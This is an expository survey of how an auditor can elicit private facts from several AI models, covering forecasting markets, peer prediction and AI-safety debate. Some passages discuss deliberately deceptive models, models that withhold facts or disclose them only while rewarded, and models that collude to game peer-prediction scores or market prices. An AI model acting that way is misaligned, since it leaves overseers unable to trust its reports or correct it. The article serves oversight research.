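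Across 12 models on HiddenBench, the best controller, which follows simple fixed rules, reached 83% accuracy. Groups that took turns speaking reached 26%, and single agents given all the facts reached about 70%. The thresholds seem to have contributed very little. Babu and colleagues report results with and without them, and the average for these 12 models differs by at most about one percentage point, whichever controller is used.

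Most of the improvement probably came from the requests for facts. On average, accuracy fell by 4.6 points when the researchers removed the move that brings in quiet agents, by 3.8 points when they removed the request for a new fact, and by 1.2 points when they removed the challenge. Removing the request to explain a disagreement did not lower accuracy. Consilience's prompts may also have helped, because they show each agent which facts only it can see and tell it to share relevant evidence, while HiddenBench's own prompts do neither.

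Stopping the discussion early risked lower accuracy. One test ran 400 trials with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the system picked at random among the moves that passed the threshold. Controllers that let the agents talk for about ten rounds got 83% right, while those that stopped after an average of three to five rounds got 63 to 65%. On a separate set of travel-planning tasks, however, the controller that could call a vote did best, with 67%.

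In the vault, both models initially report 50%, so they agree but are as uncertain as possible. A procedure that checked only for agreement would stop there, before any discussion. A controller of this kind also checks uncertainty, so its rules would call for more facts, and A or B could then supply the state of its clock.

### Agreement without pooling

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two ideal reasoners start from the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. But such reasoners can exchange estimates until they agree and still not have pooled everything they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) credits Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis with showing this in 1982. Its own example has the same structure as the two clocks. Alice knows one random bit, Bob knows another, and the question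 is whether exactly one of the bits is 1.

In the vault, A announces 50% whatever the camera's clock shows, so B learns nothing from the announcement. A likewise learns nothing from B's estimate. They agree from the start and could repeat their estimates forever without either learning what the other's clock shows.

Chu and Shen (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* One agent knows what a customer ordered and another knows what the company delivered. The delivery is acceptable if the connector is the right type and the capacity and temperature ratings are high enough. In the simplest version, there are two equally likely connectors and nothing else to check, so both agents truthfully report a 50% chance that the delivery is acceptable. The full version has 64 combinations of order and product, and Chu and Shen used 60 of them for the test.

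When the agents reported only probabilities and a formula combined them, the result was right in 44 of the 60 cases for each of the three models tested. Always answering "not acceptable" would do about as well, since only 18 of the 64 combinations are acceptable. When a program passed on the underlying facts, a model that read them was right in all 60 cases. Two of the three models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so their lower accuracy came entirely from sending probabilities instead of facts.

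Chu and Shen also give a measure of this loss. If Y is the answer, U all the private facts, P the agents' exact probabilities and S what everyone knows, the loss is

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about Y once the other quantities are known. In the vault, Δ is one bit, which is everything there was to learn.

A group can also answer correctly without pooling its facts. Wan, Wu and colleagues (*Right Answers, Wrong States*, 2026) gave groups of agents medical and disaster-response questions and checked which facts each group had put together by the end. Splitting entirely reliable facts among the agents reduced the score for reconstructing the facts by about 34%, compared with giving one model all of them, but accuracy on the question fell by only 7 to 12%. Many questions don't depend on the missing facts. An auditor who asks only whether the footage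 is live may therefore get the right answer from a group that has never compared its clocks, and has no reason to expect the right answer next time.

### When exchanging predictions is enough

Probabilities do carry all the relevant information in some cases. Suppose two sensors each detect replays correctly 70% of the time, and that for a given kind of footage, live or replayed, their errors are independent. Without a sensor reading, a replay has a probability of 50%. If both sensors indicate a replay, each model reports 70%. The combined odds are (7/3)², or 49 to 9, which is a probability of 84%. For n models, the general formula is

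logit P = logit P₁ + … + logit Pₙ − (n − 1) logit P₀, where logit p = log(p/(1 − p)).

P₀ is the probability given only what everyone knows. Every report includes that common information, so the formula subtracts the extra copies. When Chu and Shen tested this with three sensors and a shared inspection report, two Qwen models recovered the exact joint probability in all 32 cases. The formula fails for the clocks because they are not independent once the answer is given. If the footage is a replay and the camera's clock is shifted, the recorder's clock must be right.

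Sometimes a report also reveals the fact it is based on. When the odds for the recorder's clock are uneven, B can infer the state of the camera's clock from A's forecast and so knows the answer. In principle this works even if the recorder's clock is shifted with probability 0.51, where A would report 49% or 51%. In practice, the information would be lost if A rounded its report to 50%.

Collina and colleagues give a more general condition for predictors that learn from experience. Alice and Bob see different features of each case, take turns announcing predictions, and then learn the true answer. The condition involves three sets of prediction rules: Alice's, which use only her features, Bob's, which use only his, and a joint set, which may use both. For every possible distribution of cases, if some joint rule predicts better than a constant guess, some rule in Alice's or Bob's set must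 also do so, if only slightly.

If the condition holds and both parties learn well enough, their predictions end up about as accurate as the best joint rule, without either party revealing any features. Alice has learned well enough if, for any pair of values, none of her own rules would have done better than her replies on the cases where Bob announced the first value and she replied with the second. The same goes for Bob.

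Linear rules, which predict with a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, meet this condition. If no feature of Alice's or Bob's is correlated with the answer, no weighted sum of their features is either. Collina and colleagues extend this result to ideal reasoners who start with the same correct probabilities. Once the reasoners agree, their prediction is at least as accurate as the best linear rule on their combined features.

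The guarantee holds for the clocks but is worthless there, because a linear rule can't do better than 50% on them. A linear probe on the joined activations couldn't either, for the same reason. The learning version also needs a long series of cases with known answers. An auditor who wants to know about one piece of footage, and suspects that the models hold complementary facts, should ask them for those facts.

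### Disclosure before discussion

The experiments suggest that the auditor should first ask each model for its facts in a separate conversation, before the models have talked to each other or anyone has proposed an answer, so that there is no majority to give in to. Asking for facts before opinions may also reduce the models' tendency to share only what supports a preferred option, although Mansuri and colleagues did not test this. It also helps to tell each model that the others may not have its facts, and to avoid a tight limit on the length of its reply.

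The facts then go to one reasoner, either the auditor or a model. They should arrive as the models stated them, because a summary may leave out a fact that looks unimportant on its own, such as the fire in the evacuation task. In Chu and Shen's experiments, the agents could choose which facts to send, but a relay copied the values so that no agent could alter them.

In the vault, this takes two questions and one comparison. With longer lists, a single reader may overlook something, so the auditor could have several models read the complete list and then discuss it. Discussion does less harm at that point because no model still holds a fact that it might fail to mention. The agents in the forced-disclosure experiment discussed a complete list in this way, and they did better than single agents with the same facts. In the travel-planning tasks of Babu and colleagues, too, groups that started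 with split facts and simply took turns speaking got 50% right, while single agents with all the facts got 37%.

The procedure becomes difficult when there are too many facts to list. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent has a manual that gives a yes or no for each of K error codes, and a second agent knows which code has come up. If the first agent has to send its message without knowing the code, it generally needs about K bits to cover every possibility. If the second agent names the code first, a 64-entry manual requires only six bits for the question and one for the reply. With messages limited to 64 tokens (words or word fragments), asking first produced the right answer in all 100 cases, while sending as many entries as would fit produced it in 74.

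More room for messages doesn't fully solve this. With a compact code, a manual of 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model read the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when Chu and Shen allowed it eight times as much reasoning. How well asking first works also depends on the models. A small Gemma model that knew the code failed to pass it on in 32 of 50 exchanges, and its group did slightly worse than a group that sent as many entries as would fit.

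Asking first also requires someone who knows what to ask. The auditor in the vault knows the rule about the clocks and can ask for them by name. Suppose instead that nobody knows the rule, and that A and B each keep a long log. A has no reason to think that its clock matters more than the temperature of its lens, and B doesn't know what matters in its log either. A reasoner given both full logs would face the same search through pairs as an auditor who reads both models' activations without knowing which features matter. The reasoner could work in rounds, asking A about anything unusual and then asking B about whatever might be connected with it, but it would need some idea of how replays happen to recognize a connection.

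All of this assumes that the models answer as well as they can. If a model deliberately leaves its clock off the list, the procedure fails however carefully the auditor asks, unless the auditor can give the model a sufficient incentive to disclose it.

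## Rewarding models for disclosing facts that only they hold

An auditor who controls A's rewards can try to give A an incentive to disclose its clock. Rewarding whatever answer the auditor finds convincing would favour the human simulator again, so the reward has to depend on something else. Economists have long studied how to pay people for information that the payer cannot check at the time. Their oldest solution is to wait until the truth is known and then pay for accurate forecasts.

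### Paying for forecasts

A scoring rule gives a forecast a score based on the eventual outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters expect the highest score when they report the probability they believe. The logarithmic rule, for example, gives a score of log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The score is 0 if the forecaster was certain and right, −1 if p was 50%, and lower still if p was below 50%.

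Suppose A believes with 80% probability that the footage is a replay. If A reports 80%, its expected score is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = −0.72. If it reports 50%, it gets −1, so it loses 0.28 points on average by hiding what it knows. If it exaggerates and reports 95%, its expected score is −0.92. The auditor must eventually find out whether the footage was a replay, perhaps by opening the vault. Checking a random tenth of the cases and multiplying the scores in those cases by ten would be enough, as long as A cannot predict which cases will be checked.

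A market extends this to several models. They take turns changing one public forecast, and each receives the score of its new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. A model that moves the forecast from 50% to 80% gains log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 points if the footage is a replay and loses 1.32 if it is live. Chen and Waggoner (2017) point out in *Informational Substitutes* that the intermediate scores cancel, so the auditor awards only the difference between the last score and the first. If the first forecast is 50%, the total is at most one point, however many models take part.

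In the vault, where each clock is shifted with probability 1/2, A's probability is 50% whatever its clock shows. Moving the forecast away from 50% would lower A's expected score, by 0.13 points for a move to 70%, for instance. A therefore leaves the forecast alone, which gives B no information, so B leaves it alone too.

A could still signal whether its clock is shifted by moving the forecast to 51% if it is and 49% if it isn't. A would lose only 0.0003 points on average, but B, if it understood the code, would move the forecast to certainty and earn the whole point. Neither model has a reason to give up points for a signal that benefits only the other.

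The auditor could change this by giving both models the score of the final forecast. A and B would then each gain a full point if both disclosed their clocks, and neither could gain by staying silent. Alternatively, the auditor could open a separate market on each clock, where the model that sees the clock can earn a point immediately. The auditor would then need to know that the clocks matter and be able to check them later.

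### Which questions a market can answer

In 2012 the economist Michael Ostrovsky proved that if a question is separable, the forecast in such a market approaches the truth in every equilibrium. A question is separable if traders can never get stuck as A and B do, meaning that no set of starting probabilities and no forecast exist for which every trader's own estimate equals the forecast while the answer is still open. An equilibrium is a situation in which no trader could do better by changing its strategy alone. The result holds for any starting forecast and any strictly proper scoring rule (one under which a trader's expected score is highest only if it reports honestly). *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) uses this result to predict how AI traders should behave.

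The replay question is not separable, because with even odds the market gets stuck at a forecast of 50%. The question "Are both clocks shifted?" is separable. If A's clock is right, A moves the forecast to 0%. If it is shifted, A moves the forecast to 50%, and B can then settle the question. A second market on "Are both clocks right?" works the same way, and the footage is a replay exactly when both markets end at 0%.

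The market can still answer a non-separable question, such as the replay question, if the odds for the recorder's clock are uneven, because A's forecast then reveals the state of the camera's clock. Ostrovsky's theorem also assumes ideal reasoners and unlimited turns, so it gives little indication of how quickly the market would reveal the facts.

### When it pays to wait

Chen and Waggoner studied the timing of disclosure. Facts are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the others, and complements if each is worth more. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) reports that under the logarithmic rule, independent facts are complements, while facts that are independent given the answer are substitutes.

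Suppose A moves first, B second, and A again third. The table shows what each model earns on average if A discloses on its first turn and if A waits. In the clock example, each clock is shifted with probability 0.9, so the forecast starts at 18%. In the sensor example, each model's sensor detects replays correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, and the forecast starts at 50%.

| | A discloses at once | A waits for its last turn |
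|---|---|---|
| Two clocks (complements) | A 0.21, B 0.47 | A 0.47, B 0.21 |
| Two sensors (substitutes) | A 0.12, B 0.10 | A 0.10, B 0.12 |

A more than doubles its earnings in the clock case by letting B disclose first, but in the sensor case A earns more by disclosing before B uses up part of the value.

Chen and Waggoner prove that this holds for any number of traders and any order of turns. If the facts are strict substitutes, every trader discloses as early as possible in every equilibrium. If they are strict complements, every trader waits as long as possible. Both results require that different combinations of facts always lead to different probabilities, so that traders can infer each other's facts from the forecast. The vault with even odds does not meet this condition, which is why A and B never disclose, even late.

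Waiting does limited harm if the models know when the market closes, because in equilibrium traders report truthfully on their last turn. An auditor who closes the market without warning may lose the most valuable facts. Giving each model only one turn removes the reason to wait. Changing the scoring rule is not always enough, because Chen and Waggoner show that for many sets of facts no rule turns complements into substitutes.

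### AI agents as traders

Galanis had language models trade in 4,076 markets. Each market had three agents and three yes-or-no signals, each equally likely to be yes or no. The agents knew the rule connecting the signals to the answer. They took turns buying and selling shares, and each trade moved the forecast by the logarithmic rule. Their prompts listed the effects of possible trades so they did not have to calculate them. All the questions were separable, so ideal traders would have got every answer right.

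The results below are from January 2026, with eight models including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

| What each agent saw | Question | Actual signals | Median final probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | Are at least two yes? | Three yes | Almost 100% |
| One signal | Are all three yes? | Two yes, one no | Almost 100% |
| One signal | Are all three yes? | Three yes | 73% |
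| The other two signals | Are exactly two yes? | Three yes | 50% |

In the last case, as in the vault, the forecast should stay at 50% for two turns, but here an unchanged forecast carries information. The first agent would have moved the forecast to 0% if it had seen two noes, so leaving it at 50% shows that at least one of the signals it sees is yes. The second agent would then have been certain of the answer if the third signal had been no. When it also leaves the forecast at 50%, the third agent can work out that the third signal is yes. It already sees that the other two are yes, so it should move the forecast to 0%. The agents rarely managed this, although the problem is a version of a well-known puzzle that the models could describe when asked separately.

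Galanis ran another 576 markets in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better on the three easier questions but not on the hardest, where fewer markets ended with a confident but wrong forecast and more ended near 50%. That is an improvement for an auditor, since a forecast of 50% at least doesn't mislead.

In some markets the agents could also post public comments, where they could have stated their signals. Allowing comments had no significant effect on accuracy. In 99% of the markets, the agents' public comments were on average shorter than their private notes and differed from them in content. The agents became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when the market ran for nine rounds, but not on their own last turns, when openness would not have reduced their earnings. Galanis concludes that they were not planning ahead. Prompting them to maximize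 earnings over the whole market rather than the current round also made no difference.

Agents that can decline to trade may keep their facts out of the market. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports that, in pilot runs with AI agents that held private signals, those with a low tolerance for risk rarely traded. They put most or all of their money elsewhere, and the researchers removed them from the experiment.

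### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Markets of this kind need an outcome to pay on. If nobody will ever open the vault, the auditor can use peer prediction, which compares reports with each other. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. One model's report is the source and another's is the target. A third model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's report before and after reading the source's. The source earns

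log P(target's report | source's report) − log P(target's report).

Suppose a third service keeps its own log of the camera's clock, and this log is right 90% of the time. If A reports that the clock is shifted, the expert raises the probability that the log also records a shift from 50% to 90%. A earns log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 points if the log records a shift and loses 2.32 if it doesn't. On average, A earns 0.53 points if it is honest and loses 2.00 if it lies.

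Suppose there is no such log, and the only other report is B's on the recorder's clock. The clocks are independent, so the expert's probability for B's report is 50% before and after reading A's. A's reward is log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0 whether it tells the truth, lies or says nothing. More generally, an honest source's expected reward measures how much its report helps predict the other reports. The expected reward is zero for a fact that only one model holds and that is independent of everything the others know. These are often the facts an auditor most needs, because no other source can supply them.

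The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, has the same limitation. Everyone answers the same question and estimates how common each answer will be. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted, and the estimates are scored separately for accuracy. This rewards honesty because people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do. But A's knowledge of the camera's clock gives it no reason to expect any particular answer from B. If the question is about the replay, both honestly answer 50%.

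Peer prediction has some experimental support where knowledge does overlap. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of the original model answer questions from a set of about 37,000, with one copy instructed to deceive. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. Training the deceptively trained model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones restored most of the lost accuracy without using an answer key. This worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

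The scores are less reliable for judging single answers. Qiu and colleagues paired honest and deceptive copies of the same model and counted how often the honest copy scored higher. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, but on only 44% with a 3-billion-parameter one. More generally, they found that small experts often work better. They attribute this to a weak expert depending more on the source's answer, so that a misleading answer harms its predictions more. Average scores rose with accuracy across mathematical topics (a correlation of 0.80), but fell as accuracy rose for general knowledge (−0.56).

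In all these experiments, the models answered the same questions from largely the same knowledge, and no model had a fact that was unavailable to the others.

### Paying for evidence when nobody knows who knows what

The methods described so far require the auditor to know what to ask. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) proposes a mechanism for scientific questions on which many experts may have relevant facts, but neither they nor the organizer knows who has which facts.

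Their example has three equally likely explanations, one of which is the hypothesis under study. One expert has ruled out the first rival and another has ruled out the second, so together they can prove the hypothesis. Each honestly gives it a probability of 1/2. Publishing these numbers and asking again may not help much. If the experts assume they have ruled out different explanations, they become certain. If each assumes the other has the same evidence, they stay at 1/2. If they are unsure how much their evidence overlaps, they may end at about 0.69.

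The proposed mechanism is a market with a public chat. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money, and the market closes after a set period without trades. A random draw then decides which side wins, with a probability equal to the final price. The organizer invites participants to trade as if the truth would decide the winner, and to post their evidence once they have entered the market.

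A random draw settles the contracts, so nobody has to find out the truth. A contract that pays 100 if the hypothesis wins the draw is worth 50 on average when the final price is 50%. In the example, the price starts at 33%. The first expert buys at 33% and posts their evidence, which raises the price to 50%. The second buys at 50% and posts theirs, which raises it to 100%. Both experts profit, and the organizer gets the evidence as well as the probability.

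Osipov and Osipov prove that following the invitation is each participant's best choice, and that trading stops only when nobody's private facts would give a different probability from the price. The result assumes that experts can prove what they post and that unproven claims have no effect. It also assumes that there are enough participants without private facts to keep the price in line with the public evidence, so that an expert can move the price only by disclosing something. Finally, everyone must believe that the others are following the invitation.

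The belief about the others matters a great deal because the price determines the odds of the draw. If everyone expected the others to settle at 80% for no good reason, trading towards that price would be just as profitable.

Their guarantee that all the facts will come out is narrower. It applies when each fact proves or disproves the hypothesis, rules out only ways it could be true, or rules out only ways it could be false. Then either the market settles the question or every fact becomes public. A's fact about the camera's clock doesn't qualify, because it rules out one of the two ways the footage could be a replay and one of the two ways it could be live. If A posted it, the price would stay at 50% and A would earn nothing. The market could therefore close at 50% with the facts about both clocks undisclosed, without anyone breaking a rule.

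Osipov and Osipov think such cases are rare. Exactly even odds probably are rare, but near-even odds cause a similar problem. If the recorder's clock is shifted with probability 0.51, A's disclosure moves the price by one point, and B's disclosure then moves it by about 50. A therefore has a strong incentive to wait for B, but B would gain nothing by going first. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that experts don't speculate about what other experts may know. Osipov and Osipov argue informally that the assumption can be dropped.

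The evidence for the mechanism is mostly theoretical. In a 2009 experiment by Almenberg and colleagues, people traded on the order in which three genes activate each other. When the facts were private, prices failed to combine them in half the cases, but when the facts were public, prices matched the correct probability every time.

### What has to be true of the models

All these results concern participants who try to earn as much as they can. Telling a trained model about a reward may not be enough to change what it does. The agents in Galanis's markets only read about their earnings in a prompt. Qiu and colleagues used their scores in training, which is closer to what an auditor would need. But training can only reinforce disclosures that occur, and if A never mentions its clock, there is no disclosure to reward. The auditor may first have to teach A to disclose in some cases, or include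 copies that already do.

*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, treats it as an open question whether rewarding disclosure works. Economic models of disclosure usually take the sender's goals as fixed, but training can change an AI model's goals in response to what it discloses. A model that knows it is in training may try to prevent this. It might then disclose what only it knows whenever a reward is at stake and withhold it afterwards, and good training scores would not show whether it will keep disclosing.

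The institute also asks what to reward when a forecast affects the event it predicts. If guards check the recorder whenever the forecast probability of a replay is high, an intruder may give up, and the model that forecast the replay will then lose points for being wrong.

The models must also not coordinate, although this matters more for some rewards than for others. In a market that rewards forecasts according to the truth, A and B together earn the most when the final forecast is right. If they secretly compare clocks and split the reward, the auditor still gets the answer. Peer prediction lacks this protection. If A and the service that logs the camera's clock agree always to report "right", an expert that assumes honest reports will give A 0.85 points every time, compared with an average of 0.53 for honesty. Qiu and colleagues prove only that no model gains by deceiving alone. When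 they made two or three of four participants deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave the deceptive ones higher scores. A 360-million-parameter expert did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

In a market settled by a random draw, a coordinated group with enough play money could push the price to any level it wanted. Osipov and Osipov reply that the organizer can compare the final price with the evidence in the chat. This would expose a price that the chat didn't support, but it wouldn't reveal evidence that the whole group had agreed to withhold.

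UK AISI also lists as an open problem how to define "independent" for safety methods that rely on independent models. Preventing A and B from communicating may not be enough, because if they are copies of one model, they may still settle on the same false report.

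## Debate between models that hold different facts: rules and proofs

Giving A and B opposite interests can discourage them from settling on the same false report. In a debate, two models argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. It is less clear that either has a reason to reveal what only it knows. Most of the theory of debate leaves this open because it assumes that both debaters can find out the same things.

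### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Both debaters see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss.

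"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument, but if Alice had a better reply, she would have used it, so the line she chose is evidence about all the others.

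The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They regard the claim as empirical and say it may hold in some settings but not others. Their debaters choose their own answers, and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experiments often use a stricter rule. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assigns each debater a side and instructs it not to concede.

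Irving and colleagues also prove a theorem about debates with a weak judge, which they model as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With perfect play, a debate before this judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

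Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a billion. Alice states the total and the number in each half of the range, and the two halves must add up to the total. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. The judge only has to add and to test one number, but Bob has to know at every round which half contains an error. Under the theorem, he has unlimited computing power to work this out.

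It also gives him access to everything he needs. When a question is too large to show to the judge, such as a huge image, the debaters may reveal small parts of it, and the rules must prevent them from falsifying those parts. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never revealed. They want the debaters to be equally strong, so they suggest using the same model for both sides and even letting each debater read the other's earlier activations. These proposals don't cover a debate in which A sees only the camera's clock and B sees only the recorder's.

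### When opposed parties disclose what they know

Economists have long studied parties with different information. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts considered a decision maker who depends on parties with a stake in the decision. The parties can prove facts but may withhold them. Competition between them does not always bring out all the relevant facts, but if their interests are sufficiently opposed, it can make up for the decision maker knowing little about the subject and thinking little about the parties' motives.

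In a two-sided dispute, a fact that damages one side helps the other, so the side it helps will prove it if it can. The fact stays hidden only if the side it damages is the only one that can prove it. Even then, the judge may be able to infer it from that side's silence.

To see both effects, suppose that the footage is a replay only if both clocks are shifted. A argues that it is a replay and B argues that it is live. If the recorder's clock is right, B proves this and wins. If the camera's clock is right, only A can prove it, and A does not. But if the camera's clock were shifted, A would prove that, because the proof would raise the chance of a replay from 25% to 50%. So when A offers no proof, a judge who knows that A can read the camera's clock can conclude that the clock is right.

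Each debater in this example knows which state of its clock helps its case, but neither would know this under the original rule, where the footage is a replay if exactly one clock is shifted.

### Two clocks and two silent debaters

This analysis of the vault is inferred from the rules of the game and is not a published result. Each clock is again shifted with probability 1/2. A argues "replay" and B argues "live". Each debater can either prove the state of its own clock or say nothing. The judge believes only what the debaters prove, rules for the more probable side, and tosses a coin if the two sides are equally probable.

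Suppose the debaters decide at the same time whether to disclose.

| | B is silent | B discloses |
|---|---|---|
| A is silent | The judge tosses a coin | The judge tosses a coin |
| A discloses | The judge tosses a coin | The judge knows the answer |

A expects to win half the time in all four cases. This includes the case where both disclose, because A doesn't know the recorder's clock, which is equally likely to decide the debate for either side. The same is true for B. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to stay silent. It is also an equilibrium for both to disclose, but the reward gives the debaters no reason to prefer it, so training on wins and losses would not teach them to disclose.

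Taking turns makes disclosure less attractive. If A goes first and proves the state of its clock, B knows both clocks and so knows the answer. If the footage is live, B proves the state of the recorder's clock and wins. If it is a replay, B discloses nothing and the judge guesses at random. A therefore wins none of the live cases and half of the replays, or 25% overall. If A instead discloses nothing, it keeps its 50%, and B gains nothing by disclosing on the last turn.

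Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that this is justified. In the vault example, if A argues that the question cannot be settled, B can refute this only by settling it, which requires both clocks. A could therefore win by honestly admitting ignorance, even though A and B have distributed knowledge of the answer.

The equilibrium depends on even odds. Suppose the camera's clock is right and the recorder's clock is shifted with probability 0.51. If A proves that the camera's clock is right, the chance of a replay rises to 51%. A judge who always rules for the more probable side will then decide for A, unless B proves that the recorder's clock is right. So A can win the debate with an advantage that would earn it almost nothing in a forecasting market. But a judge who cannot tell 51% from 50% will treat the odds as even, and A will have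 no reason to present its proof.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) includes a related proposition that competitive debate always has an equilibrium in which the debaters' messages add nothing to what everyone already knew about the answer. The paper presents this as the worst case, so it shows that competition alone doesn't guarantee improvement, but not that debaters will usually reach this equilibrium. The paper also says that debaters rewarded for reaching a consensus suppress their disagreements.

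### Rules that break the silence

The auditor can change the vault's rules in several ways, and the same kind of calculation shows what each change would do.

The judge could hold silence against a debater. If A has disclosed its clock and B says nothing, a judge who knows that B can prove the state of the recorder's clock will conclude that the recorder's clock favours A. A then wins all the replays and loses all the live cases, so disclosing no longer reduces its chance of winning. If B can provide this proof only 90% of the time, the judge should still rule against silence. A would win 55% of the debates by disclosing, which gives it a reason to go first, and the judge would be right in 95% of them.

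The debaters could also question each other. Suppose B may ask A about the camera's clock, A has to answer, and the judge infers nothing from silence. B then wins every live case and half the replays, or 75% of all cases. The advantage that made A unwilling to disclose gives B a strong reason to ask. But the judge is right in only 75% of cases, because B still hides its own clock when the footage is a replay. If A may ask in return, the judge always reaches the right answer. But B then wins only half the time and has no reason to ask the first question, so it is safer for the judge to question both debaters.

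A bonus for disclosure works best when the debaters submit their facts at the same time, in sealed form. Disclosure then doesn't change their chances of winning, so any bonus is enough. If they take turns before a judge who infers nothing from silence, the bonus has to be worth more than a quarter of a win to make A go first, and more than half a win to make B prove a fact that makes it lose the debate. The auditor should give the bonus only for facts that the answer depends on, or the debaters will prove trivial ones.

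The auditor can keep the game zero-sum by deducting each bonus from the other debater's reward. This matters because Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both debaters for seeming honest. The judge has no independent test of honesty, so the debaters could collude by telling lies that fit together.

Finally, before assigning sides, the auditor could have the models exchange their facts. If both debaters can prove the state of both clocks, the one arguing for the truth will do so and win. Letting the debaters read each other's activations would achieve part of this, but B might learn the state of the camera's clock that way and still be unable to prove it to the judge.

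### How much the debaters' knowledge differs

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, gives a formula for how much a debate can gain from differences in knowledge. The paper represents the outputs each model can produce as a subspace of one shared space, and the judge's standard as a direction w of length 1 in that space. The best score a model can reach alone is the length of the part of w that lies in its subspace. Let K be this score for the better model, and let η be the length of the part of w that only the other model adds. The gain from debate is then

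Δ = √(K² + η²) − K.

If K is 0.8 and η is 0.1, the gain is only 0.006. If η is 0.6, the gain is 0.2, so six times as much private knowledge gives about 32 times the gain. Irving and colleagues suggest using one model for both sides, which makes the debaters evenly matched. But η is then zero, so on Young's account debate adds nothing to what one model could achieve by criticizing its own answers.

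The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that debate gives access to everything in the two subspaces combined, which an auditor would want to prove. Young does argue that models will disclose what they know in an example where each has private knowledge that improves the score, since a debater that withheld it would lose to its opponent's argument. Young therefore regards debate as a way to elicit latent knowledge, with a second model taking the place of a probe. A and B lack this incentive to disclose, because neither clock improves a debater's case by itself.

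Young also examines answers that need a contribution from both models, and finds that competition can prevent such answers. Each debater can either contribute its knowledge or argue for its own position. Both receive a score for the joint result, and a debater that argues also gets a bonus λ. For example, the joint score might be 1 if both contribute, 0.6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. If A moves first and λ is 0.3, A expects 1 from contributing, because B will then contribute too, and 0.9 from arguing. If λ is 0.5, A expects 1.1 from arguing, so both debaters argue and the joint score drops to 0.6. A argues when λ is above 0.4, the difference between the joint scores when both contribute and when neither does.

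These payoffs differ from those of the original game, where the debaters share none of the reward, but they suggest weakening the competition when the answer has to be assembled from several models. Similarly, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that opposed debaters can be less useful for learning than cooperating ones. It also shows that even slight noise in the judge's feedback can disproportionately harm accuracy.

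### Arguments that nobody can refute

Debate can also fail when both sides have the same facts but limited time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people in 2020, mostly on simple physics questions with surprising answers. This work led Barnes to describe the obfuscated arguments problem, where a debater can easily produce a false argument that the opponent cannot refute in any practical amount of time.

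Suppose Alice makes an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong, and Alice may not know either. If Bob picks a step at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the error. The original game treats his failure to refute Alice as evidence that she is right, so the judge would accept the false conclusion. The PSPACE theorem avoids this only because it assumes Bob can find the wrong step, however much computation that takes.

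*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. In one version, one debater, Alice, claims that a long computation, parts of which may consult human judgment, will probably end in "yes". At each step she states the probability that the next bit is 1, and a random number that both debaters help generate then determines the bit. The other debater, Bob, can stop her at any step he disputes, and the judge checks only that step.

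The judge would typically need millions of samples to check even one disputed step, according to the protocol's formula. If that step is a human judgment, each sample is another human judgment. The protocols also cover only a limited class of problems, and both debaters must be able to carry out the computation.

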